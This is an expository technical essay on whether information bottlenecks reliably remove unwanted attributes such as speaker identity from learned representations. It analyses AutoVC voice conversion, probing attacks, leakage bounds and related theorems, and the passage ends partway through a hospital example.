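# Can information bottlenecks reliably remove unwanted attributes from learned representations?

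## What an information bottleneck is and what it means to remove an attribute

An information bottleneck is a limit on how much information a machine learning model's internal representation can carry about the model's input. One use of such a limit is to remove unwanted attributes. For example, a call centre may want to analyse what callers say without keeping their voices, and a hospital may want to share features computed from X-rays without revealing more than the diagnosis. The hope is that a representation with limited capacity will, after training, contain what the task needs and leave out the unwanted attribute. AutoVC, a system that converts one person's voice into another's, relied on this idea.

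An encoder, usually a neural network, turns a recording X of someone reading a sentence aloud into a representation Z, which may be a list of numbers or a string of symbols. A decoder turns Z back into speech. In voice conversion, Z is a content code, meant to hold what the person said but not who said it, and the decoder gets the new voice from a separate source. Other systems replace the decoder with a classifier that predicts something from Z, such as the words or a diagnosis.

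A layer is an information bottleneck only if it limits how much information about the input passes through it, and some layers called bottlenecks do not. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks in which each part of the representation must predict one concept that people can name. Training rewards each part for containing its concept but does not penalize it for containing more, so in the worst case a part could encode the entire input.

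### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an attribute S whose values s have probabilities p(s), it is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A choice between two equally likely speakers has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two makes 90% of the recordings, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because the speaker is easier to guess. Identifying one of 40 equally likely speakers takes log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits. Forty is a realistic number of speakers, matching the test recordings of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public competition in disguising voices (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*).

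Mutual information is the average reduction in the entropy of S from observing Z: I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z), where H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. The 40 speakers in that test are 20 women and 20 men. If a code reveals only the speaker's sex, an observer still has 20 candidates, or 4.3 bits of uncertainty, so the code leaks 1 bit. A code that narrows the candidates to two leaks 4.3 bits, and one that identifies the speaker leaks all 5.3.

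The same measure yields three quantities that are easy to run together. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, keep them apart:

- the rate, I(X;Z), is everything the representation carries about the input;
- the utility, I(Z;Y), is what it carries about the task variable Y, such as the words;
- the leakage, I(S;Z), is what it carries about the unwanted attribute.

The leakage, I(S;Z), measures how much seeing Z improves an attacker's beliefs about S on average, when those beliefs are scored with a logarithmic penalty. The attacker here is ideal, with knowledge of all the relevant probabilities and unlimited computing power. For the rate, a simple upper bound is often enough. For example, a code of 100 symbols from a codebook of 1,024 entries carries at most 1,000 bits, because each symbol carries at most 10 bits.

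Much of what follows relies on the data processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states it as I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, which means that computing on data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else. In the chain from speaker to recording to code to decoded speech, each step can lose information about the speaker and no later step can restore it, so if the code contains no information about the speaker, neither does anything computed from it.

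The guarantee applies only to a chain, where the decoder learns about the original recording through the code alone. Real systems often give the decoder other information about the recording. For example, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lists among its targets a VoicePrivacy baseline that combines a quantized bottleneck code with the original pitch of the voice. The baseline's output can leak whatever the pitch curve reveals, however little information the code carries.

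### The original objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. Classical compression theory requires the engineer to say in advance which distortions of a signal matter, and for speech nobody knows the right answer. Their way out was to name a second variable, Y, and let it decide. The encoder should minimize

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

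The first term penalizes each bit the code keeps about the input. The second rewards bits about Y, and β sets the weight of that reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0, the best code maps every input to a single point and so carries no information. As β grows, the code may become arbitrarily detailed. Speech looks like a promising case because a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a code could discard much of the information in the wave and still keep every word.

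This expression does not include the unwanted attribute S. Tishby and his co-authors were not trying to hide anything, and they mention that Y might be the transcript or, if the goal is to recognize speakers, the speaker's identity. When Y is the transcript, the objective penalizes a bit about the speaker exactly as much as a bit about background hiss. The optimal code drops speaker information that doesn't help predict the words, but it may keep information that does.

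There is still a good argument for using the rate as a privacy tool. *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who does not know which attribute an attacker will target. Because the attribute reaches the code only through the input, I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). The designer cannot control the last term without knowing S, and so can only limit the total rate, I(X;Z). In one experiment, on images of handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue, the task was to read the digit and the attacker wanted the colour. A heavier penalty on the rate reduced the leakage while accuracy on the digits stayed the same. This test was about as favourable as possible, because the colour was independent of the digit and so no help in reading it. On photographs of faces, with attributes that did correlate with the task, leakage also fell as the rate fell, and a smaller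 representation reduced it further. Lower leakage still falls short of zero leakage, though, and how far short depends on how one defines removal.

### Four meanings of "removed"

Someone who reports that a representation no longer contains the speaker may mean any of four things:

- The representation is statistically independent of the attribute: I(S;Z) = 0, and seeing the code changes nobody's odds on any speaker.
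- The attribute is invisible to linear predictors, which can only add up the representation's components with fixed weights.
- A given attacker tried to find the attribute and failed.
- The model does not use the attribute in doing its job.

Independence between Z and the attribute implies the other three meanings of removal. Xu and colleagues show that when the two are independent, no family of predictors, linear or not, can extract information about the attribute from Z. Every attacker can therefore only guess, and a model that sees the input only through Z cannot use the attribute. None of the three weaker meanings implies independence, and they do not imply one another except in special cases, such as when the attacker is restricted to linear predictors.

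An attribute can be invisible to linear predictors and still be recoverable. Suppose a representation has two dimensions, and inputs with one value of the attribute fall in equal numbers into the upper right and lower left corners of a square, while inputs with the other value fall in equal numbers into the remaining two. Both groups then have the same average position. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages are exactly the condition under which no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. But the corner still determines the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use four such clusters in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* to show that the predictions of an ordinary four-way classifier trained on the guarded representation can reveal the attribute completely.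 They also prove that this cannot happen with a two-way classifier under certain assumptions.

The full bit about the attribute was in the representation all along, in a form that a linear predictor could not read, so this is consistent with the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues compare it to decrypting an intercepted message, which adds no information about the enemy's plans but makes the information usable. Later processing can therefore greatly help an observer with limited means, and a test with a weak observer provides little evidence about what a stronger one could recover.

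Most empirical claims of removal rest on an attacker failing to recover the attribute. The simplest attacker is a probe, a classifier trained on the frozen representation with labeled examples to test whether it can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. For speaker identity, the usual score is the equal error rate (EER). In the 2024 challenge, the attacker had some recordings of each known speaker and a copy of the anonymization system. It anonymized those recordings, trained a speaker recognizer on other speech anonymized the same way, and scored the similarity of each pair of recordings. Pairs that scored above a threshold counted as the same speaker. Raising the threshold rejects more true matches but accepts fewer false ones, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two types of error are equally frequent, each measured as a share of the pairs where it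 could occur. An EER of 0% means the attacker is always right, and random decisions would produce 50%.

The test set had 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so at an EER of 25% the attacker wrongly rejects about 250 same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts about 5,160 different-speaker pairs. Even without any disguise, the recognizer had an EER of 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women.

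A high EER depends on the attacker as well as the representation. Four of the systems entered in 2024 scored 40% or more against the organizers' attacker, which looks close to ideal. The organizers then invited teams to attack those four and three baseline systems. The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, although the systems had not changed. Scores measured against different attackers are therefore not directly comparable. *LiveAnon* (2026) reports its results under the 2024 and 2026 protocols separately because the later one has a stronger attacker. The EER is also an average, so it can stay the same while the risk to a particular person rises, as Tomashenko and her co-authors acknowledge. It also does not convert directly into bits of leakage.

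The last meaning, that the model does not use the attribute, requires a different kind of study. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model trained to predict words. A linear probe on BERT's representations could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then deleted, one after another, the directions that linear classifiers relied on, until no classifier beat that 59% baseline. BERT's word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Doing the same for fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%.

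A representation can therefore contain easily readable information that the later layers don't depend on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found two newer methods more precise than the original deletion method, so the exact figures probably deserve less weight than the contrast between the two properties. For privacy, information that the model ignores is still a risk, because anyone who receives the representation can exploit it. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that the model cannot be using a property if a probe for it performs at chance. Given the four corners example, that conclusion seems safe only if the probe is at least as powerful as the layers that follow.

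### The question in exact form

Of the four meanings, only independence holds against unforeseen attackers. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) makes it a constraint of the optimization: maximize I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0, where R is the rate budget. A code that ignores the input always satisfies both constraints but carries no information about Y. A useful code exists only if some change in the input probabilities changes the distribution of Y but not of S. This is impossible when, for instance, the task variable Y and the attribute S are the same.

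In that problem, the designer demands zero leakage, which requires knowing what S is and how it relates to the input. An ordinary bottleneck limits only the rate, I(X;Z). The data processing inequality gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), so a rate of zero removes all information about the speaker, but also about the words. At higher rates, with 40 equally likely speakers, the inequality guarantees some uncertainty about who is talking only if the code for the entire recording carries fewer than 5.3 bits.

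The remaining question is whether a rate limit can remove the attribute while keeping the representation useful. Fix a joint distribution of the input X, task variable Y and attribute S, a rate budget R, and a minimum utility u > 0 that some code within the budget can reach. When does every code Z with I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(Z;Y) ≥ u also have I(S;Z) = 0?

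## The voice conversion design that relied on a bottleneck to remove the speaker

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, wanted to convert voices without first collecting recordings of the source and target speakers reading the same sentences. Several systems that did this used adversarial training, in which two networks compete, but such training is hard to get working. AutoVC instead used an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with two changes. The decoder received the speaker's identity separately, and the designers tuned the width of the compressed layer by hand. They expected that at one particular width, the limit on information would remove the speaker's identity and keep the words.

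It worked well as a voice converter. Listeners rated its naturalness above 3 out of 5 for every combination of male and female voices. Two rival systems almost always scored below 3, and natural speech scores about 4.5. The design could also imitate people who weren't in its training data, using 20 seconds of their speech. *RT-VC* (2025) calls it one of the earliest systems to do this and identifies the same bottleneck idea in NaturalSpeech 3, a 2024 speech generator with separate bottlenecks for prosody, content and acoustic detail.

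### From recording to converted voice

AutoVC operates on spectrograms that divide a recording into 62.5 frames per second and list each frame's energy in 80 frequency bands.

A speaker encoder reduces a recording to a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers that characterizes the voice. Qian and colleagues trained the encoder beforehand on 3,549 speakers and then left it fixed. It was trained to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person and different embeddings to recordings of different people.

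A content encoder produces the content code from the spectrogram, with the source speaker's embedding attached to every frame. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring frames, and recurrent layers then run through the sequence in both directions, giving 32 numbers per frame in each direction. The encoder keeps only one frame in 32 from each direction. This leaves 64 numbers for every 32 frames, or about half a second of speech. The code therefore has 125 numbers a second, one fortieth of the 5,000 in the spectrogram.

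The decoder copies each piece of the code across 32 frames, attaches a speaker embedding to every frame, and rebuilds the spectrogram. A separate network, the vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into sound.

During training, the embedding always belongs to the person in the recording, and the content encoder and decoder learn together to minimize

L = E‖X̂ − X‖² + μ E‖X̃ − X‖² + λ E‖E_c(X̂) − C‖₁.

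Here X is the original spectrogram, X̂ the reconstruction, X̃ a rough reconstruction from before the decoder's final refinement, E_c the content encoder and C the content code. The last term, the content loss, penalizes differences between the content codes of the reconstruction and the original. Both weights, μ and λ, were 1.

To convert a voice, the user feeds the source recording to the content encoder and gives the decoder the target speaker's embedding instead of the source's. Training never includes such a mismatched pair. No term in the loss measures conversion quality or penalizes speaker information in the code, so the design relies on the bottleneck's width alone to remove the speaker.

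### Why the encoder should drop the speaker

The decoder gets the speaker's identity from an embedding, so the code doesn't need to carry the voice. If the code is as wide as the spectrogram, the encoder can copy its input, voice included, and reconstruction is perfect. As the code gets narrower, the encoder has to leave something out. Leaving out words makes the reconstruction worse, but leaving out the voice does not, because the decoder can restore it from the embedding. Training should therefore remove the voice first, and words only when the code gets narrower still. Some width in between should have room for everything except the speaker. *MP6* (Morshed, 2021), a university programming exercise that one of AutoVC's authors later revised, teaches that conversion fails if the code is too wide and that speech is unintelligible if it is too narrow.

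A follow-up system, SpeechSplit, has separate encoders for words, rhythm and pitch, each with its own bottleneck. In *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that an encoder drops what the decoder can get elsewhere, provided the bottleneck is "binding", or too narrow to carry everything. To test this, they deliberately made the rhythm encoder too wide. When they replaced only the rhythm input, listeners heard the rhythm, pitch and voice all change, while replacing the speaker label changed nothing. All the information was passing through the rhythm encoder, and the decoder had learned to ignore the other inputs.

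A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let U be the speaker, and suppose the decoder reconstructs X perfectly from the code C and the speaker. The code must then distinguish all the different recordings that one speaker could make, so H(C|U) ≥ H(X|U). If the code can hold at most B bits, H(C) ≤ B. Subtracting gives

I(C;U) = H(C) − H(C|U) ≤ B − H(X|U).

The leakage cannot exceed the spare capacity, so a code with no spare capacity leaks nothing. But the bound is useful only if the code's capacity matches H(X|U) extremely closely. With 40 equally likely speakers, it rules nothing out unless the spare capacity for the whole recording is below 5.3 bits, and nobody knows H(X|U) for real speech to anything like that precision. AutoVC also limited how many numbers the code contained, not how many bits. At ordinary 32-bit precision, 125 numbers a second can hold 4,000 bits a second. The bound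 did not strictly apply either, because the reconstruction was never perfect. In practice, the right width had to be found by trial and error.

### Three widths compared

Qian and colleagues trained AutoVC on 40 speakers with three different bottleneck widths. For each version, they trained a classifier with three hidden layers to identify the speaker from the content code. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

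| Version | Numbers per second in the code | Reconstruction error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Chosen | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The broad pattern matches the prediction. Going from the wide code to the chosen one removes most of what the classifier could use, with a moderate increase in reconstruction error. Narrowing the code further quadruples the error and removes little more. However, no tested width removes the speaker completely. The classifier's accuracy is almost five times chance on the chosen code and still three times chance on the narrow one, which had already lost a good deal of content. If the 12.0% accuracy on the chosen code carried over to new recordings, Fano's inequality, which converts accuracy into a minimum amount of information, would put the leakage at no less than 0.14 of the 5.3 bits. The true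 figure could be much higher, since a better classifier might find more.

It might also be lower, because Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, where a classifier can beat chance by memorizing individual recordings. Without a score on held-out recordings, we can't tell how much of the excess is memorization. The wide version also had its content loss switched off (λ = 0), unlike the chosen one, and that loss helps limit how much information each number can carry. Some of the gap between 12.0% and 70.5% may be due to this change rather than the width.

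The paper also compares AutoVC with an adversarial system. Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, trained a classifier to identify the speaker from the code while training the encoder to make it fail. A new classifier of the same design could then identify 20 speakers with 45.1% accuracy, down from 91.6% without the adversary. On the same 20 speakers, Qian and colleagues got 14.2% from AutoVC's code, where chance is 5%, and concluded that tuning the bottleneck's width removes the speaker more effectively than adversarial training. That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody ran the same probe on both codes. Qian and colleagues took the 45.1% from the earlier paper, where the probe was a deep convolutional network that could combine evidence from neighbouring steps of the code.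 Their own probe was a simpler, fully connected network, so the gap partly reflects the difference between the probes.

Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2021) later tested AutoVC in *Improving Zero-shot Voice Style Transfer via Disentangled Representation Learning*. They argued that nothing in its training guarantees that the content code is free of speaker information. Their own system adds a penalty on the estimated mutual information between the content code and the speaker embedding. Using a two-layer classifier, they identified the speaker 9.5% of the time from AutoVC's code and 8.1% of the time from their own system's code, so on this probe the plain bottleneck did nearly as well as the explicit penalty.

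The damage to the words looks more serious. *VoiceMixer* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) retrained AutoVC twice, once keeping one frame in 16 and once keeping one in 32, and ran a commercial speech recognizer on the converted speech. The recognizer's word error rate was 8% on the original recordings. With one frame in 16, the error rate was 39% and a classifier identified the speaker 10.3% of the time. With one in 32, as in the original AutoVC, speaker accuracy fell to 4.5% but the word error rate rose to 62%.

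All of these probes are small classifiers. Attackers trained specifically on converted speech can do far better. In *Expose Your Disguise*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered the source speaker with up to 90.99% accuracy across seven conversion methods.

### What the theorem proves

Qian and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee, which they call Theorem 1. It assumes that a person's speaker embedding is the same in every recording and different from everyone else's. It also assumes that every speaker's speech carries the same amount of information, and that speech is a statistically stable process with a limited memory and a finite number of possible frames. The number of dimensions in the code is

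n = ⌊n* + T^(2/3)⌋,

where T is the number of frames and n* is the length of the best lossless code for the recording when the speaker is known. Under these assumptions, the theorem asserts, there is an encoder and a decoder for each T such that two things happen as T grows. The training loss goes to zero, and the converted speech approaches the distribution of the target speaker's real speech with the same content, with the difference measured per frame.

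The extra T^(2/3) dimensions are a safety margin for recordings that need a longer code than average. The extra length they need typically grows like the square root of T. The margin grows faster than that, so nearly every recording fits when T is large, but it grows more slowly than T, so it becomes a negligible fraction of the whole code.

To bound the leakage, the appendix uses the subtraction shown earlier. Leaving out some terms for the rare recordings that don't fit, it arrives at

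I(C;U) ≤ 1 + T^(2/3) h,

where h is the most information that one dimension can hold. Dividing both sides by T gives a right-hand side of 1/T + h/T^(1/3), which goes to zero. The leakage per frame therefore vanishes, and the rest of the proof relies on this limit as its evidence that the code is free of the speaker.

But every encoder passes that test. A code cannot reveal more about the speaker than there is to know, so I(C;U) ≤ H(U), and H(U) does not depend on the length of the recording. For 40 equally likely speakers,

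I(C;U)/T ≤ 5.3/T → 0.

If an encoder copies the entire spectrogram into the code, anyone who receives the code can recognize the voice. Yet for a one-minute recording of 3,750 frames, the code leaks at most 0.0014 bits per frame about the speaker's identity, and for an hour-long recording the limit is 60 times smaller, even though the code can fully reveal that identity in both cases. The leakage per frame stays small even with many more speakers, since 33 bits are enough to give everyone alive a unique number.

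Removing the speaker depends on limiting the total leakage, and the theorem's bound on that total gets looser as the recording gets longer. Even if each dimension held only one bit, the margin would be 25 bits for a two-second clip, enough to single out one person among 33 million, and 241 bits for a minute of speech. AutoVC's dimensions are real numbers and could hold far more. Qian and colleagues acknowledge in a closing note that the capacity per dimension can be unbounded without the content loss, in which case the theorem does not apply.

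The theorem also shows only that a suitable encoder exists, not that training will find it, and other systems reach the same loss. For instance, the encoder from the proof could use six spare one-bit dimensions to record which of the 40 speakers is talking, and the decoder could read the speaker from those bits and not use the embedding. Reconstruction would be as good as before, and encoding the reconstruction would give the same code, so the loss would still go to zero. But swapping the embedding would have no effect, and the output would still be in the source speaker's voice. Lee and colleagues saw this failure in practice when they trained models without a bottleneck or without their additional training losses. Those models could only reproduce the source speech.

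Even a code with zero leakage can convert speech incorrectly. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a result of this kind for images. In its example, a code records the angle from which a picture shows a car, but for one type of car it records the mirror image of the angle. The code is independent of the type of car, and a decoder that also receives the type can reconstruct every picture. But transferring the code from one type to the other produces a car that faces the wrong way.

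An equivalent for speech would be a code in which 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no" when Alice speaks, and the reverse when Bob speaks. If both say the two words equally often, the code contains no information about who is speaking, and a decoder given the speaker's embedding always produces the right word. But converting Alice's voice to Bob's turns every "yes" into "no". The proof in AutoVC's appendix does not exclude codes like this, because it compresses each person's speech with the code that is best for that person and does not make the codes agree. Its last step requires the code to have nearly the same distribution whenever different people say the same thing, so conditional leakage must be low. The appendix infers this from low overall leakage, but the example shows that it does not follow.

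The theorem shows that, given the speaker's identity, a code barely longer than the theoretical minimum is enough to reconstruct long recordings almost perfectly, so removing the voice from the code need not make reconstruction worse. Together with the bound on spare capacity, this is a good reason to try narrowing the code until reconstruction begins to worsen, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will by then contain no information about the speaker. The SpeechSplit paper also has a theorem, which requires the speaker, words, rhythm and pitch to be independent of each other and each bottleneck to have exactly the right capacity. The paper acknowledges that these conditions are stringent and may not hold in practice.

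### The source's pitch leaks through

A year after AutoVC, Qian, Jin and colleagues (2020), two of whom had also developed AutoVC, found that its bottleneck let some pitch information through. In *F0-Consistent Many-to-Many Non-Parallel Voice Conversion via Conditional Autoencoder*, they used AutoVC to convert speech between four men and four women, making 160 conversions in each direction. The pitch of the output should have followed the target speaker's range. Instead, the measurements had two peaks, one at the target's usual pitch and one at a pitch typical of the opposite sex, and the converted voice would suddenly jump between them.

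Their explanation follows from AutoVC's design. The speaker encoder learned to tell people apart from short clips, so its embedding contains little about how a particular person's pitch rises and falls, which would take hours of speech from each speaker to learn. The decoder therefore cannot infer the pitch from the embedding, and the reconstruction loss favours an encoder that passes it through the bottleneck. During conversion, the pitch in the code then conflicts with the new speaker's embedding. The bottleneck thus tends to remove whatever the speaker embedding already supplies, and any characteristic of the speaker that the embedding leaves out is treated as content. Pitch may well be part of what the classifiers detected in AutoVC's code, since men and women tend to speak in different ranges.

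The remedy was to give the decoder the pitch as well. For each frame, the new system takes the logarithm of the source speaker's pitch and rescales it using that speaker's average and spread, which removes most of the difference between high and low voices. It then rounds the result to one of 256 levels, with an extra value for frames that have no pitch, such as those in an "s" sound. The decoder learns to use the speaker embedding to shift this pitch curve into the target speaker's range. Because the decoder now receives the pitch separately, the encoder no longer needs to use capacity on it.

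To check that the code no longer contained the source's pitch, Qian, Jin and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained a new decoder that received the code and the speaker embedding but no pitch curve. If the source's pitch were still in the code, the new decoder could have learned to use it. Instead, the pitch of its output stayed within the target's range but varied randomly. The researchers took this as evidence that the bottleneck had largely removed the source's pitch. The test is fairly demanding because the new decoder trained on this code, but it covers only pitch and not other traces of the speaker. In a second test, they fed the decoder a flat pitch curve, and the output's pitch was nearly flat too.

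Listeners preferred the new system to the original in 93.4% of comparisons for male-to-female conversion and 82.7% for female-to-male. The figure was 67.3% for male-to-male conversion and 51.8%, close to an even split, for female-to-female. The improvement was largest where the leaked pitch had clashed most with the target voice.

This remedy works well for conversion but less well for hiding who is speaking. The source's intonation bypasses the bottleneck, as in the VoicePrivacy baseline that passes on the original pitch, though here the average pitch is removed. The timing of the speech also survives, because AutoVC changes little besides timbre. Intonation and timing can both carry traces of the speaker.

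Developers still combine a tight bottleneck with a separate pitch input. *SDP-Codec* (2026), a speech compression system, does so with a single small codebook, and a classifier identified speakers less accurately from its code than from those of three competing systems. One of the three, MSRCodec, kept substantial speaker information in the prosody part of its code. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) also found that speaker information can survive in some discrete codes, and recommends testing content codes for it before assuming they contain none.

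## Why attributes pass through a bottleneck

An unwanted attribute can pass through a bottleneck because the code has room left over once it holds what the task needs, or because the task information itself reveals the attribute. Narrowing the code removes the leftover room, but it cannot separate an attribute from a task that correlates with it.

### The leakage identity

Suppose an encoder computes the code Z from the input X alone, perhaps with added noise, and S is the attribute. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total that Z reveals about X and S together is the same whichever of the two comes first:

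I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S).

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the recording learns nothing more about the speaker from a code computed from it. That leaves the identity that Atashin and colleagues used to argue for limiting the rate:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

The leakage is the rate minus the information that someone who already knows the attribute would still learn about the input from the code. If a code carries 100 bits about a recording, and a person who knows the speaker would still learn 97 bits from it, the code leaks 3 bits about the speaker.

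A rate limit controls only the first term on the right. For example, a recording might contain one of two words spoken by one of two speakers, with all four combinations equally likely. If the words and the speakers are each numbered 1 and 2, a one-bit code could give the word, the speaker, or whether the two numbers match. All three codes have a rate of 1 bit, so a 1-bit limit allows any of them. The first leaks nothing about the speaker, the second identifies the speaker, and the third leaks nothing about the speaker but is useless for recognizing the word.

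*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that at each rate r, the leakage can take any value between a lower and an upper curve. The lower curve is never below r − H(X|S), because someone who already knows the attribute can learn at most H(X|S) more bits about the input. The upper curve never exceeds r or the total information the input carries about the attribute. A recording contains much more than the speaker's identity, so H(X|S) is large and the lower bound on leakage is zero at any practical rate. The rate of a speech code is therefore a poor guide to its leakage.

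The two curves coincide in one special case, when the attribute is an exact copy of the input with probability 1 − δ and a blank otherwise. Each bit of rate then leaks 1 − δ bits about the attribute, whichever encoder is used.

### A training loss built on the identity

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, used the identity to train encoders. The obstacle is the term I(Z;X|S), which equals H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), because nobody can compute these entropies for real data. Their solution was a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code and the attribute together. Its average logarithmic error cannot be lower than the true entropy H(X|Z,S), so

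I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) − E[log p(X|Z,S)],

where p is the decoder's estimate. The encoder cannot affect H(X|S), so training can ignore it and minimize the other two terms, which are the rate and the reconstruction error.

The decoder receives the attribute, as AutoVC's decoder received the speaker embedding, so that including it in the code doesn't improve reconstruction. Here the rate term also penalizes every useless bit. If the decoder didn't receive the attribute, a few bits identifying the speaker would improve the reconstruction of every frame, so they would be among the last information removed as the bottleneck was tightened.

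For an encoder that also has to predict a task variable Y, the full objective is to maximize

E[log p(Y|Z)] − (β + λ) I(Z;X) + λ E[log p(X|Z,S)],

where β sets the general pressure to compress and λ the extra pressure to remove S. Training estimates the rate by measuring how much the distributions of codes differ between pairs of inputs. It needs labels for the attribute, but the finished encoder does not.

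The loss is an upper bound on the leakage, up to the unknown constant H(X|S). Adversarial training uses a lower bound, because a classifier's success at predicting the attribute shows only the minimum amount that leaks. If the classifier is weak, the encoder can prevent it from finding the attribute and still leak. Minimizing an upper bound avoids this weakness. But since the constant is unknown, we can't tell from the loss how many bits still leak, and we have to test for leakage with a separate attack.

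Moyer and colleagues ran such attacks on 45,222 US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person was above a $50,000 threshold and the attribute to hide was gender. Classifiers trained after the encoder was finished identified gender with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% and 88.8% for two earlier methods. Task accuracy was 84.2%, matching the better of the earlier methods. However, always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time, so the code still leaked information about gender. By Fano's inequality, it leaked at least 0.14 of the 0.91 bits needed to specify gender. On a second dataset, with 1,000 credit records, the attacker did no better than guessing the more common age group. That result is weak evidence that the bottleneck removed age, because the task predictions were also barely better than a constant guess.

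### Spare capacity

Under some conditions, limiting the rate is enough and the designer needs no labels for the attribute. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the task. They call a code sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the task, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). For a sufficient code and any nuisance S, they prove that

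I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the code's spare capacity, or the rate it uses beyond what the task needs. The proof uses the leakage identity. Given S, the code has at least as much information about the input as about the task, so I(Z;X|S) ≥ I(Z;Y|S). Since S is independent of the task, knowing S doesn't make the code less informative about the task, so I(Z;Y|S) ≥ I(Z;Y). Therefore I(Z;X|S) ≥ I(Z;Y), and substituting this into the identity gives the bound.

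A sufficient code is minimal if no other sufficient code has a lower rate. When the input fully determines the task variable, as a clear recording roughly determines its transcript, a minimal code has no spare capacity and contains nothing about any nuisance, labeled or not. The loss from Moyer and colleagues covers only the attribute in its training labels, but it penalizes leakage of that attribute even when it correlates with the task, a case the nuisance result does not address.

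Achille and Soatto also prove a converse, that some nuisance (something irrelevant to the task) always accounts for the spare capacity, except for a remainder of at most H(Y|X). This remainder is zero when the input determines the task. The theorem doesn't establish what the nuisance is, and it could be background hiss, room echo or the speaker's voice.

Speaker identity is especially likely to fit through a bottleneck because it takes few bits. Suppose a content code carries 50 symbols a second from a codebook of 1,024 entries, or 500 bits a second, and the words and their delivery use 99% of that. The remaining 5 bits a second could identify one of 40 speakers in just over a second, and anyone alive in less than seven. Like the margin in AutoVC's theorem, this spare capacity adds up over the length of a recording.

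These results mostly settle when a rate budget R and a required utility u together force the leakage to zero. If the attribute is independent of the task, the leakage is at most R − u, so it must be zero when the code has to use its whole budget for the task. But if the budget is even slightly above the lowest rate that allows the required utility, the guarantee fails for any attribute that the input reveals at all, because an encoder could use the excess rate to carry a noisy signal about that attribute.

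Whether a trained encoder does this depends on its loss. If a fixed-width bottleneck has spare capacity, removing speaker information would not improve the loss, so training does not push the encoder to remove it. Keeping it may even help, for example if recognizing an accent makes the words easier to predict. Speaker information and content compete for capacity only once the code is full.

A penalty on the rate encourages the model to remove useless bits even when there is room for them. Almudévar and colleagues added one to concept bottleneck models, which are usually trained without it. The penalty on the part of the representation assigned to a concept C is I(Z;X|C), the information about the input that remains in that part once the concept is known. By the leakage identity, with the concept in place of the attribute, this equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;C), which is the spare capacity. In practice,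 a small network predicts the representation from the concept alone, and training penalizes the prediction error.

The weight β of such a penalty is hard to choose. Achille and Soatto show that minimizing H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) gives a code that is both sufficient and free of nuisances in the limit as β goes to zero. But the penalty on each useless bit also goes to zero in that limit, so imperfect training may leave such bits in the code. A larger β penalizes them more strongly, but the best code may then drop some information that the task needs.

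Achille and Soatto trained one network to predict 40 attributes of faces in photographs, and a second to generate images from the first one's representation. As they strengthened a related penalty, on the information stored in the first network's weights, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the generated images became more random, while hair colour, sex and expression stayed the same. Compression kept these details because the classifier needed them, regardless of whether somebody might want them hidden.

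### Correlation with the task

An attribute can leak even from a code with no spare capacity. Suppose a hospital wants to share whether a patient has a condition (Y) without revealing whether the patient is over 65 (S). Half of the patients have the condition, and half are over 65. Of those with the condition, 90% are over 65, compared with 10% of those without it.

The ideal code for the task is the diagnosis itself, Z = Y. It has a rate of 1 bit and none to spare. Its leakage is

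I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

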